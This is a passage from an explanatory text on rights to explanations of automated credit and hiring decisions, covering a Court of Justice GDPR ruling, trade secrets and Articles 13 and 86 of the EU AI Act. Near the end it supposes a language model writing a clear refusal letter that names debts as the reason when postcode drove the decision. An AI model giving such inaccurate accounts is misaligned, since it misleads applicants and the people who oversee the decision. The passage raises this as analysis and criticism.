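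It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, under the lender's model from the discussion of sufficient reasons, an applicant with a steady job (3 points), savings (1) and a missed payment (−4) scores −0.5 after the fixed deduction of 0.5, so the lender refuses the loan. A guarantor would add 1 point and lift the total above zero, so the lender could truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor. Most people would find this explanation more useful than the model's five numbers, though the numbers are more complete.

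The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold information. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure, which was absent in Loomis, doesn't guarantee the applicant access to any particular information.

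This right covers only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. The same court widened that category in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose staff seriously reconsider each score could still fall outside the rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for credit, jobs or education. Article 13 concerns what a developer must tell the organisation that uses its system. The system has to be transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover:

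- what the system is for, and how accurate it is;
- known circumstances that could make it dangerous;
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- any features it has that help to explain its output;
- how people should supervise it.

Much of this resembles what Coglianese and Lehr asked government agencies to disclose. Nothing on the list requires the developer to publish weights or reverse engineer the model.

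Under Article 86, someone subject to a significant, harmful decision that relied on a high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's rule does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

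The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so an applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 can expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

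### Reasons that are useful and reasons that are true

A lender can meet much of what these laws require without understanding its whole model. For example, it can rerun an application with a guarantor added to see whether that would have changed the decision. This works even if nobody knows what any of the model's weights do. So a lender cannot refuse all explanation on the grounds that its model is a black box.

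The answer may still give a poor idea of how the model works. The applicant with the missed payment would also have got the loan without it, because the total would then have been 3.5. Both statements are true, but the one about the guarantor is more useful to the applicant, who can look for a guarantor but can't undo a missed payment. The missed payment explains more of the decision, because it counts four times as much as a guarantor. A lender can still pick whichever statement makes its model look better.

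Explanations that nobody has tested on the model are worse. A lender might ask a language model to write the refusal letter, or use a method such as LIME, which approximates the lending model's behaviour near one case. The letter could give the applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal that was based on their postcode. It would be clear, concise and easy to act on, and the applicant might spend a year paying off debts that had not affected the decision.

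Such a letter would fail the Court of Justice's standard, which requires the principles "actually applied", but the applicant could not tell this from the letter. To find out, someone with access to the model would have to rerun the application with only the debts changed. This test is less reliable when the lender's model is a chatbot, which may give different answers to the same application.
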